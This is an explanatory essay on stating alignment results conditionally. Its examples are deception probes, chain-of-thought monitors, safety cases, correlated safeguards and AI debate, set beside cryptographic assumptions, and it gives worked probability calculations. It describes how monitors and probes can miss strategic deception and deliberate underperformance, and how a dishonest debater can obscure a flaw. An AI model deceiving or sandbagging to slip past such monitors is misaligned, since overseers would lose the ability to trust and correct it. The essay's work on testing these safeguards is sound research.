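# Stating alignment results conditional on explicit assumptions about how models are built and trained

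## What it means for a safety claim to depend on a model's structure

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Many of its results hold only for models of a certain kind. For example, a technique for reading a model's internal state may work only if the model stores information in a simple form, and a technique for reviewing a model's reasoning works only if the model writes its reasoning down. Models designed or trained differently may lack these features. Researchers can deal with this by stating a result conditionally, which means listing the features the result needs, testing for each one, and repeating the work when a feature disappears.

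Whether the claim "this probe detects deception" is true depends mostly on the model the probe reads, even though the claim is worded as a statement about the probe, which is a small classifier.

### What the probe needs from the model

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through a stack of layers, each made up of many simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how each layer turns the data into something more abstract. In an image model, for example, early layers may pick out edges while deeper ones pick out faces. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, which stay fixed afterward. When the model processes a sentence, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). These activations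 change with every input.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examines Gemma 3 models, which represent each token at each layer as a list of numbers. The list has 1,152 numbers in the smallest of these models and 5,376 in the largest, and it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way of weighting the numbers before adding them up. If a model encodes a concept as a direction, researchers call this a linear representation.

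To build a deception probe, researchers collect transcripts, label each one honest or deceptive, run them through the model and record the activations at some layer. They then fit a classifier, usually a simple one that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the classifier also correctly sorts transcripts that weren't used to fit it, they report that the probe detects deception.

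The deception that worries safety researchers is narrower than error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a system's systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model that is simply wrong does not qualify. With that meaning in place, the claim with its premises showing is:

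> This probe detects deception in this model if the model stores deception as a direction in its activations, the transcripts labelled deceptive contain real deception, and the direction is the same when the model is in use.

Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Smith and colleagues argue that a deception detector can work only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. They compare this with interrogation, which works (to the extent that it does) because people tend to be more stressed when they lie. Detection would be easiest if the model had a deception feature that was always active when it deceived, whether as a cause of the lie or a by-product. At the other extreme, the model could be just a huge table of stored answers. An outside observer would call some of those answers lies, but a classifier could find no pattern in the table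 that marks them. An intermediate case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks because its search keeps arriving at them, though no component represents a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues do not think language models work in quite this way, but they offer the example as proof that regular behaviour need not have a single internal cause. Kumar tested the premise that a single direction represents deception, using predictions fixed in advance, and rejected it for Gemma 3, partly because a probe trained on one kind of deception did badly on others.

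The condition about the training transcripts sounds like a matter of careful bookkeeping, and it is harder than that. Smith and colleagues found three ways in which a transcript can look deceptive without being a clear case of strategic deception:

- The behaviour may be a reflex. If researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the model is probably executing a trained response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.
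- The model may be playing a part. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance that MASK would count as dishonest, but it surrounded the words with descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as in a short story.
- The prompt may have changed what the model believes, in the practical sense that the new belief predicts its behaviour. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it held to that identity under ordinary questioning. They think it more accurate to call those answers honest.

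A probe fitted to transcripts like these might be detecting role-play very well, and it would still get high test scores because the test transcripts have the same flaw. In one of Kumar's datasets, 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no genuine deception, since the model answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. The probe scored those examples the same way it scored the successful lies, so it may well be responding to the instruction.

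A probe that works in the laboratory may work less well in use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other sets of transcripts. It did well on one and only somewhat better than chance on another, in which the model deliberately underperforms on a test. Probes trained directly on each set separated honest from deceptive answers well, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction for it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also perform poorly on long contexts and conversations of many turns, both of which are common in the ordinary use of any popular chatbot.

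### Where today's models get their structure

Deception probes rely on one feature of current models. Other safety methods rely on features that come from how developers build and train the models, and three facts about that process matter most.

Most leading models use the transformer architecture, which has a mechanism called attention that helps the model draw on the parts of the input most relevant to what it is processing. As the model computes a single token, information can only move from earlier layers to later ones, and the number of layers is fixed.

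In pretraining, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model are mostly text that people wrote. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers refine in post-training. One of the main post-training tools is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two prominent forms: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases them on whether the answer is correct and so suits mathematics and programming.

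Third, many recent models, known as reasoning models, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "a sugar cube" and then interprets each line of the riddle to fit that answer. A reasoning model compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Someone reading the second response can see which alternatives came up and why the model dropped them.

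Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a model's chain of thought can matter for safety. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results, which it then reads back as new input. Korbak and colleagues define the externalized reasoning property as the claim that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes.

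That property has two parts. Models need to write out their reasoning because of their architecture, and the text is readable because pretraining leaves them with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. A new architecture could remove the need to write while leaving any remaining text readable. Extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes alone could make the text unreadable even if the model still needs to write it, since a reward for correct answers doesn't favour plain English. Korbak and colleagues caution that even with both parts intact, the reasoning that matters for safety may be missing from the text.

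### Structural premises and what they buy

A structural premise is a statement about a model's design, training or computation that a safety claim depends on. Papers often call it an assumption. Two examples are "this model stores deception as a direction" and "this model cannot plan a complicated action without writing the plan down". A structure-exploiting method is an alignment method that works because models have a particular structure. Examples include a probe for deception and an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour.

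Researchers accept such premises because they make hard problems much easier. Without a premise about how a model stores information, someone looking for deception would have to consider every pattern that thousands of activations could form across dozens of layers. If deception is stored as a direction in activation space, a simple classifier and a modest number of transcripts are enough to find it, and the probe takes very little compute to run. But the result is then established only for models that satisfy the premise, however similar other models look from outside.

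Much larger plans make the same trade-off. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. One of their five core assumptions is that developers will keep building frontier systems within the current paradigm. They argue that an effective plan for reducing the risks would be infeasible without a basic model of how AI will be developed. They acknowledge that some other approaches could offer more general theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear whether those would be ready in time. For anyone who thinks powerful systems could arrive by 2030, as Shah and colleagues find plausible, this is a strong argument for relying on structure, but it does little for a reader who wants assurance about kinds of systems that nobody has built yet.

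### Premises about deployment and about people

Safety claims also depend on conditions outside the model, which are easiest to see in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Developers in nuclear power and aviation already produce them. A safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. In the paper's account, the scope covers the system's architecture, training process and safeguards, and who has access to it.

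Some of the premises in a safety case therefore concern deployment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to justify these before turning to the model's behaviour. Its examples are that the weights are secure from human actors and that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. For the deception probe, one such premise is that every conversation passes through it, which would be false if someone stole the weights and ran the model without the probe.

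Other premises concern people. Clymer and colleagues describe an argument that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. The argument relies partly on a red team, a group that searches for ways to make the system do harm, and works only if the team is good enough at finding them compared with the system's users. The probe likewise depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the transcripts (Yoo and Skapars used another AI model, GPT-4o) and whoever investigates its alarms.

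It helps to separate these kinds of premise because they fail at different times and need different checks. A security audit can show that the weights are secure, but not that the model represents deception as a direction. Retraining the model can make the probe unreliable even if access rules and staff stay the same. The premises can overlap, though. A customer who fine-tunes the model is using a form of access, and the fine-tuning may change the structure the probe relies on. A grader labels transcripts as deceptive or not, but whether the deception is real is a structural question because it depends on what the model was computing when it wrote the transcript.

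### Paradigm change and the expiry of results

A paradigm change is a change of architecture or training method large enough to put existing structural premises in doubt. How large depends on the premise. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. Korbak and colleagues use the word more narrowly, and treat the move from human feedback to reasoning models trained on outcomes as a paradigm change. Some researchers are exploring models that reason in latent space, meaning in activations that never become text. Such a model could fit Shah and colleagues' definition even though a chain-of-thought monitor could not read its reasoning.

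Stating the premise lets a reader check whether a safety claim still applies. "This probe detects deception" doesn't include a date or name a model, so someone who reads it two years later can't tell whether it applies to a newer system. With the conditional version, the reader knows to check whether anyone has retrained the model since the researchers fitted the probe, and whether the new model still stores deception as a direction. If nobody knows, the original evidence no longer supports the claim for the new model, although the probe might still work on it and the result may remain true of the old one.

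Some authors already state such conditions. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes its approach conditional on leading systems continuing to look like language models whose chains of thought a monitor can use. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) identifies two kinds of change that could end readable reasoning: new training practices, such as different rewards in reinforcement learning, and new architectures, such as latent reasoning. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a set amount of additional training. Once the system has passed those margins, the developer must prepare a new case. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking whether a safety case holds and revoke the system's certification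 if new evidence invalidates it.

Shah and colleagues also describe two ways their premise could prove wrong. Progress within the current paradigm might stall before AI becomes dangerous, in which case much of their research would no longer be relevant, but much of it would no longer be needed either. Or a new paradigm might replace the current one, making many of their plans inappropriate and requiring them to reconsider the whole approach.

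## How to write a conditional claim and calculate what it supports

A conditional claim has five parts: a premise, a scope, a tolerance, a conclusion, and an observation that would refute the premise. The earlier claim about the deception probe had three premises and a conclusion, but it included no numbers and did not specify what evidence would count against it. The table below fills in the missing parts for one of those premises, that the model stores deception as a direction. All its figures are invented.

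| Part | Example for the deception probe |
|---|---|
| Premise | At layer 20 of the model, the same direction marks every kind of deception |
| Scope | One named version of the model, in English conversations of up to 20 turns, for the next six months |
| Tolerance | A classifier fitted to one kind of deception may miss up to 2% of the transcripts of any other kind |
| Conclusion | The probe misses no more than 2% of deceptive conversations |
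| Refuting observation | A classifier fitted to one kind of deception misses more than 2% of another kind |

### Making a premise testable

Nobody could test the premise if it were written as "representations are linear", because that wording doesn't specify which concepts and layers it covers or how well a direction has to separate one concept from another. People could argue over it by citing concepts that a direction does or doesn't capture, without settling anything about deception.

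"This model stores deception as a direction" is more specific but still hard to refute. If researchers search for the direction and don't find it, a defender of the premise can reply that they looked at the wrong layer or used poor transcripts. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski notes that logic alone does not stop an analyst from holding an assumption that the data cannot contradict, and that analysts often shift the burden of proof by keeping such an assumption until someone disproves it.

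The version in the table avoids this problem because it predicts the result of a particular experiment. Researchers could collect transcripts of five kinds of deception, fit a separate classifier to each kind, and try each classifier on the other four. The premise fails if a classifier misses more than 2% of the deceptive transcripts in any of these 20 tests. Because a classifier that flagged everything would never miss, the researchers also need to limit false alarms, for example by setting each classifier to flag 1% of honest transcripts.

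Putting a number in the premise also shows how much data the test needs. To say with 95% confidence that a classifier's miss rate is below 2%, researchers have to test it on about 150 deceptive transcripts and find no misses. A test on 30 transcripts could refute the premise but would do little to support it.

The tolerance is there because a premise can be slightly false and still good enough. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a theory adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the task requires. Newtonian mechanics is not strictly correct but is adequate for many purposes, though clearly not for calculating the orbitals of electrons. Similarly, a model might represent deception only roughly along one direction, and this could matter less for a probe that needs to catch most lies than for one that needs to catch nearly all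 of them.

The scope should include a period of time as well as a model and a type of input. Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case to a deployment window, and regulators would have to reassess the system before a developer could extend the window. Each case must also conclude that the probability of the system causing a catastrophe during the window is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

### Allowing for a false premise

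Suppose researchers have established that the probe misses 2% of deceptive conversations if the premise holds. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the probe also needs to know how likely the premise is to be false, and how badly the probe would do in that case. Ord and colleagues give the formula for combining these. If A stands for "the premise holds", then

P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A)

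The vertical bar means "given that", so P(failure | A) is the probability of failure given that the premise holds. P(A) is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

Ord and colleagues developed the argument for catastrophic risks, using A to mean "the argument is sound". They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

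For the probe, take some invented figures. It misses 2% of deceptive conversations if the premise holds and 50% if it does not, and the researchers' credence in the premise is 0.9. Then

P(miss) = 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.018 + 0.05 = 0.068

The overall miss rate is 6.8%, more than three times the rate the researchers measured. If their credence in the premise is only 0.6, the miss rate is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.212, or 21.2%.

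The correction can be large even for an ordinary figure like 2%. Ord and colleagues say it matters mostly when the reported probability is very low, since it might change an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. But their example assumes that the argument is very unlikely to be flawed, and a structural premise about a language model is usually much less secure.

Researchers can also use the calculation to see where more work would help. Halving the probe's miss rate under the premise, from 2% to 1%, would reduce the overall rate only from 6.8% to 5.9%. Evidence that raised credence in the premise from 0.9 to 0.95 would reduce it to 4.4%. Looking for such evidence might instead lower the credence, which would be a good reason not to rely on the probe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator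 that some people feared could destroy the Earth. The upper bound on the risk of operating it depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

The 6.8% is an average over two cases, not the miss rate a developer should expect when running the probe on thousands of deceptive conversations. On these figures, the probe will miss either about 2% of them or about half, and the developer doesn't know which. A developer who would accept a steady 6.8% might still be unwilling to take a one-in-ten chance of missing half, so it is worth reporting the two cases separately as well as the average.

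### Claims with several premises

Most claims rest on more than one premise. The probe works only if the model stores deception as a direction, the training transcripts contain real deception, and the direction stays the same when the model is in use. Suppose researchers assign each premise a probability of 0.9. If the three are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that they all hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

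If the premises are not independent, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Each premise has a 10% chance of failing. At worst, the failures never coincide, so the chance that at least one premise fails is 30%. At best, they always coincide, and the chance is 10%. If the probe misses half of all deception whenever any premise fails, its overall miss rate is between 6.8% and 16.4%.

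The range of possible joint probabilities widens quickly as the number of premises grows. If ten premises each have probability 0.9 and are independent, the probability that all of them hold is about 0.35. If they may be dependent, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. A long list of individually plausible premises may therefore provide very little assurance.

Researchers can avoid assuming independence by taking the premises in order and estimating how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these credences gives the joint probability, even if the premises depend on each other. This suits the probe, because a direction can stay the same in use only if it exists. Ord and colleagues use the method to divide an argument's soundness into the soundness of the theory, of the model that applies the theory to the problem, and of the calculations. They treat the calculations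 as independent of the rest, and warn against taking them for granted. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. A bug in the code that computes a probe's miss rate would undermine the claim even if all three of its structural premises held.

### When safeguards share a premise

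Developers often respond to an unreliable safeguard by adding others, a strategy known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, and using all ten is no safer than using one.

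Real safeguards are likely to be somewhere in between, and a shared premise is one reason. Imagine two monitors that each miss 10% of deceptive conversations, independently, if premise A holds. If A fails, both miss everything. They could be two probes fitted to the same transcripts, for instance, in which case A would include the premise that the transcripts contain real deception. A developer who took A for granted would calculate that both monitors miss the same conversation 1% of the time. With a credence of 0.9 in A, the joint miss rate is

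0.01 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.109

or 10.9%. One monitor alone would miss 19%, so the second monitor does help. But a third would reduce the joint rate only to about 10.1%, and no number of further monitors could bring it below 10%, because all of them fail if A does. Two monitors that relied on separate premises, each with a credence of 0.9 and independent of the other, would jointly miss only 3.6%.

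Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several safeguards. Dung and Mai looked for potential common causes among seven alignment techniques by judging which of seven general problems could defeat each one. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model rather than a person rates outputs, is vulnerable to six of the seven. Weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor, is vulnerable to the same six, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the techniques' shared training process and assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

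Dung and Mai find a more promising pair in debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and modifies internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only problem that clearly affects both is that a model may generalize from its alignment training in dangerous ways. But the table leaves out the premise that representation engineering most obviously depends on, which is that safety-relevant behaviour is linked to stable internal representations. Dung and Mai mention in their introduction that the technique may fail without this link, so the count for that technique is incomplete. They describe their analysis as highly exploratory, and the table's entries are their own judgements rather than measurements of how often the techniques fail together.

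Experiments provide some evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that different people write to the same specification fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of this experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who used 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, drawing on 23 models and three programming languages. They found that the programs shared failures to a substantial degree. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A developer who uses one AI model to check another should therefore treat "the monitor and the monitored model have different blind spots" as a separate premise and test it.

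### The standard cryptographers set for assumptions

Cryptographers have long proved that a code is secure if a particular computation is hard. They usually cannot prove security outright, because that would require proving that certain computations are hard, and nobody knows how to do that. As Naor explains in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), such a conditional proof shows that either the system is secure or the assumption is false.

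Naor illustrates the danger with a story about two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice has designed a new signature scheme, a method for signing digital messages so that nobody else can forge the signature. When Bob asks what assumption it depends on, she describes one that involves two new components of her own design and amounts to saying that nobody can forge a signature. Bob might reasonably wonder whether the assumption is any weaker than "this signature scheme is secure". If it isn't, the proof gives him no new reason to trust the scheme.

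Naor proposes that an assumption should be falsifiable, meaning that if it is false, someone can demonstrate this. He focuses mostly on public challenges. One example is the assumption that large numbers are hard to factor. In Naor's version, no program that runs within a given time has more than a given probability of factoring the product of two random primes of a given size. A cryptographer can test this by publishing a suitable challenge and inviting anyone to solve it. If someone does, everyone can check the answer quickly.

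Naor grades assumptions by how much work it takes to check a refutation. Factoring is in the best category, "efficiently falsifiable". The worst of his three categories, "somewhat falsifiable", includes assumptions for which the checker may have to run the attacker's program. Some assumptions don't fit even that category, such as the assumption that a secret number can be extracted from any program able to produce a certain pair of numbers. To refute it, someone would have to show that there is no way to extract the secret from some such program, which is much harder than solving a puzzle. "This model stores deception as a direction" is similarly hard to refute, because a critic has to show that no direction works.

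Naor considers a proof interesting when it bases a security requirement that is hard to falsify on an assumption that is easy to falsify. This is a good standard for conditional claims about AI too. Researchers can't directly check whether a probe will catch deception in next month's conversations, but they can check now whether classifiers fitted to one kind of deception work on another.

In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) worried about a sharp increase in new assumptions, some of them hard to separate from the constructions that used them. Their main principle is that cryptographers should rely on assumptions that are independent of the construction. An alignment researcher would violate this principle by assuming that "the direction our probe uses tracks deception in deployment", which is nearly the same as assuming that the probe works. A premise about the model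 itself is better because other researchers can test it with their own methods, and their results apply to every technique that relies on it.

Cryptographers don't always meet this standard. Naor notes that common ciphers such as AES do not seem to yield any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". He also says that a major reason to adopt an assumption is the history of attempts to break it, which his classification leaves out.

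### Where the comparison with trained models fails

That history is much less useful for AI models. Factoring is a fixed mathematical problem, so every year that nobody finds a fast method adds a little evidence that it is hard. A developer can release a new model every few months, and a premise that survived many tests on the old model may be false of the new one. A long record across many different models would be some evidence about the next one, but only if it resembles them.

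A refutation may also be much harder to agree on. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the two primes and comparing the result with the published number. If researchers present a transcript in which a probe missed a deceptive answer, the probe's defenders may reply that the model was playing a part or believed what it said. Smith and colleagues found this ambiguity in existing examples of deception. A testable premise about deception therefore needs a rule for labelling transcripts, which researchers should fix before running the test.

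Cryptographers can specify the distribution from which they draw a challenge, such as random primes of a certain length, but nobody can specify the distribution of conversations people will have with a chatbot next year. Although anyone can attempt a factoring challenge, running a probe requires access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models do not generally give to outsiders. The people best placed to refute a premise about such a model therefore work for the company that benefits if the premise holds.

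Naor faced a version of this problem in cryptography. Attackers can break a mathematically secure system by measuring a device's power consumption, for example, and people often call the human user the weakest link. Naor wanted cryptographers to make falsifiable assumptions about physical devices and what users can do, but he left this as an open problem.

### Premises that nobody has listed

A critic might say that this gives false comfort, because nobody can list every premise on which a claim depends. Ord and colleagues accept the general point that an argument can allow for errors in some of its parts but can't fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that many hypotheses may fit the known facts equally well, although our minds are "unfitted to conceive"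 them.

Experience with safety cases also supports the critic. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often omit important considerations and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern when he analysed the crash of an RAF Nimrod MR2 aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on how the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both, with outside experts preparing the risk case. The experts would look for missing premises and for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail.

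The calculation can also include the chance that a premise nobody has thought of is false. Suppose the researchers set this chance at 5% and assume that the probe would then miss half of all deception. The overall miss rate rises from 6.8% to 0.95 × 0.068 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 9%. The 5% is the least certain figure in the calculation, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. Track records can help to set it. Ord and colleagues take estimates that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers under close scrutiny, and use them as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws in published arguments. A similar record for alignment would show how often published results failed for unlisted reasons.

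Ord and colleagues also recommend finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought and a probe that reads its activations both find no deception, an unlisted flaw in one method is less likely to matter, unless the other has the same flaw. None of this removes the problem completely, and the objection is strongest against claims of very high reliability. A developer who claims a one-in-a-million failure rate has to argue that unlisted premises contribute less than one in a million, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

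### Credences, ranges and sensitivity analysis

Another objection is that the credences are guesses. We don't have a large collection of similar models from which to calculate how often a premise about deception holds, so one researcher might say 0.9 and another 0.6, and the estimated miss rate would be three times as high with the second credence.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about the probability of an AI catastrophe. It compares the situation to engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when there were also no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to get imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model with a probe as its safeguard faces such a choice.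 Using the 2% figure without a credence in the premise would still be a guess, because it treats the premise as certain.

This is a good argument for using rough credences, but not for presenting the result as precise. Manski calls that habit "incredible certitude". His 2011 paper describes how the US Congressional Budget Office predicted in March 2010 that health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The letter to Congress gave no range for that figure, although it gave a broad one for the following decade. A miss rate of 6.8% could mislead in the same way if readers saw it without the guesses behind it.

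Researchers can address this with sensitivity analysis, which means changing a calculation's inputs to see how much the result changes. The table below shows this for the probe, assuming throughout that it misses 2% if the premise holds.

| Credence in the premise | Probe misses 10% if the premise fails | Misses 50% | Misses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
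| 0.6 | 5.2% | 21.2% | 37.2% |

If the probe would still catch 90% of deception when the premise fails, even researchers who disagree strongly about the premise can agree that the overall miss rate is about 5% or less. If it would catch only 10%, their disagreement greatly affects the estimated miss rate. Researchers could find out which case applies by testing the probe on a model known to violate the premise.

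It can also help to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the developer will deploy the model only if the overall miss rate is below 5%, and the probe misses half of all deception when the premise fails. The developer needs a credence of at least 0.94 in the premise. People who can't agree on an exact credence may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.94.

Manski's own approach doesn't use credences. He starts from what he calls the law of decreasing credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less credible the conclusion. Strong assumptions give a precise answer, while weaker ones usually give a range, which Manski thinks can win wider agreement. He recommends reporting the conclusions that follow from several sets of assumptions, so that readers can see what each set adds.

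Suppose again that the probe missed 2% of deceptive transcripts in testing. Without a premise about how conversations in use compare with the test transcripts, its miss rate in use could be anything from zero to 100%. Now add the premise that at least nine-tenths of deceptive conversations in use resemble the test transcripts closely enough for the 2% to apply. The probe might catch all or none of the remaining tenth, so its miss rate is between 1.8% and 11.8%. Only the strongest premise, that all deceptive conversations in use resemble the test transcripts this closely, gives a miss rate of exactly 2%.

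The premise that nine-tenths of conversations resemble the test transcripts does not support a miss rate below 5%. A developer who needs that rate could assume that all conversations resemble the transcripts, which is convenient but hard to defend. The developer could instead collect examples of the remaining tenth and measure how many the probe catches. The probe would have to catch about 70% of them to bring the overall miss rate below 5%.

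## Proofs that rest on assumptions, and attempts to do without them

The deception probe's miss rate came from tests, but alignment researchers also prove theorems. A theorem may assume something about a model's structure, and then its conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption. Researchers may instead use what they believe about the structure to find a proof that would be valid even if they were wrong. A few researchers look for methods that need no assumptions about structure.

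### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debate ends, rather than compare every destination.

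Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim and treat it as an empirical question. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, debate raised a classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the classifier saw only six pixels of each image.

Their theorem concerns an idealised debate judged by a polynomial-time algorithm instead of a human. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play optimally, a debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

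For example, the question might be how many primes are below some 200-bit number. Alice gives a total and says how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

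To play his part, Bob has to know which half contains the error. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 2^100 steps, more than any computer could complete. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe such results only as analogies and don't expect practical systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

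They also stress that debate does not restrict the debaters' structure, so the theorem doesn't require linear representations or a readable chain of thought. It still requires assumptions about what the debaters can compute and what strategies they learn in training, and these assumptions are structural too.

### When nobody can find the flaw

The premise about computing power turned out to matter. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can say which one is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about factoring. Alice claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

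Bob knows that Alice is wrong, because a fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to win he has to pick an interval that contains a factor, which amounts to factoring the number. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. Bob will probably pick the wrong interval and lose, even though both debaters know that Alice's claim is false.

The example doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor the number. But it shows that we can conclude little from the theorem about debaters with realistic limits. The problem also arose in Barnes's experiments, without anyone designing it in.

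*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced the premise about computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater can win using only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements also stays constant as the task grows. For instance, a person checking a legal contract drafted by a model would check the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

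In exchange, the debating models must be able to write out their reasoning in enough detail that careful people could have checked all of it. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The 2025 paper calls this a significant sacrifice, because in the original form of debate the models could go straight to the disputed point. The 2023 theorem also doesn't cover a model that reaches correct answers by steps it can't put into words.

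### The stability assumption

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 paper's protocol, the debaters can again go straight to the disputed point, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. Human judgement settles the last round. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right.

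Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into 100 intervals and exactly one contains a factor. Bob can say that each interval has a 1% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know which interval it is in, so she will probably choose one with no factor and earn almost nothing, because Bob's estimate there is wrong by only one percentage point.

Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If her argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary, he can say that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His probability for each step is again off by only one percentage point, but together these probabilities imply that her conclusion is certainly false.

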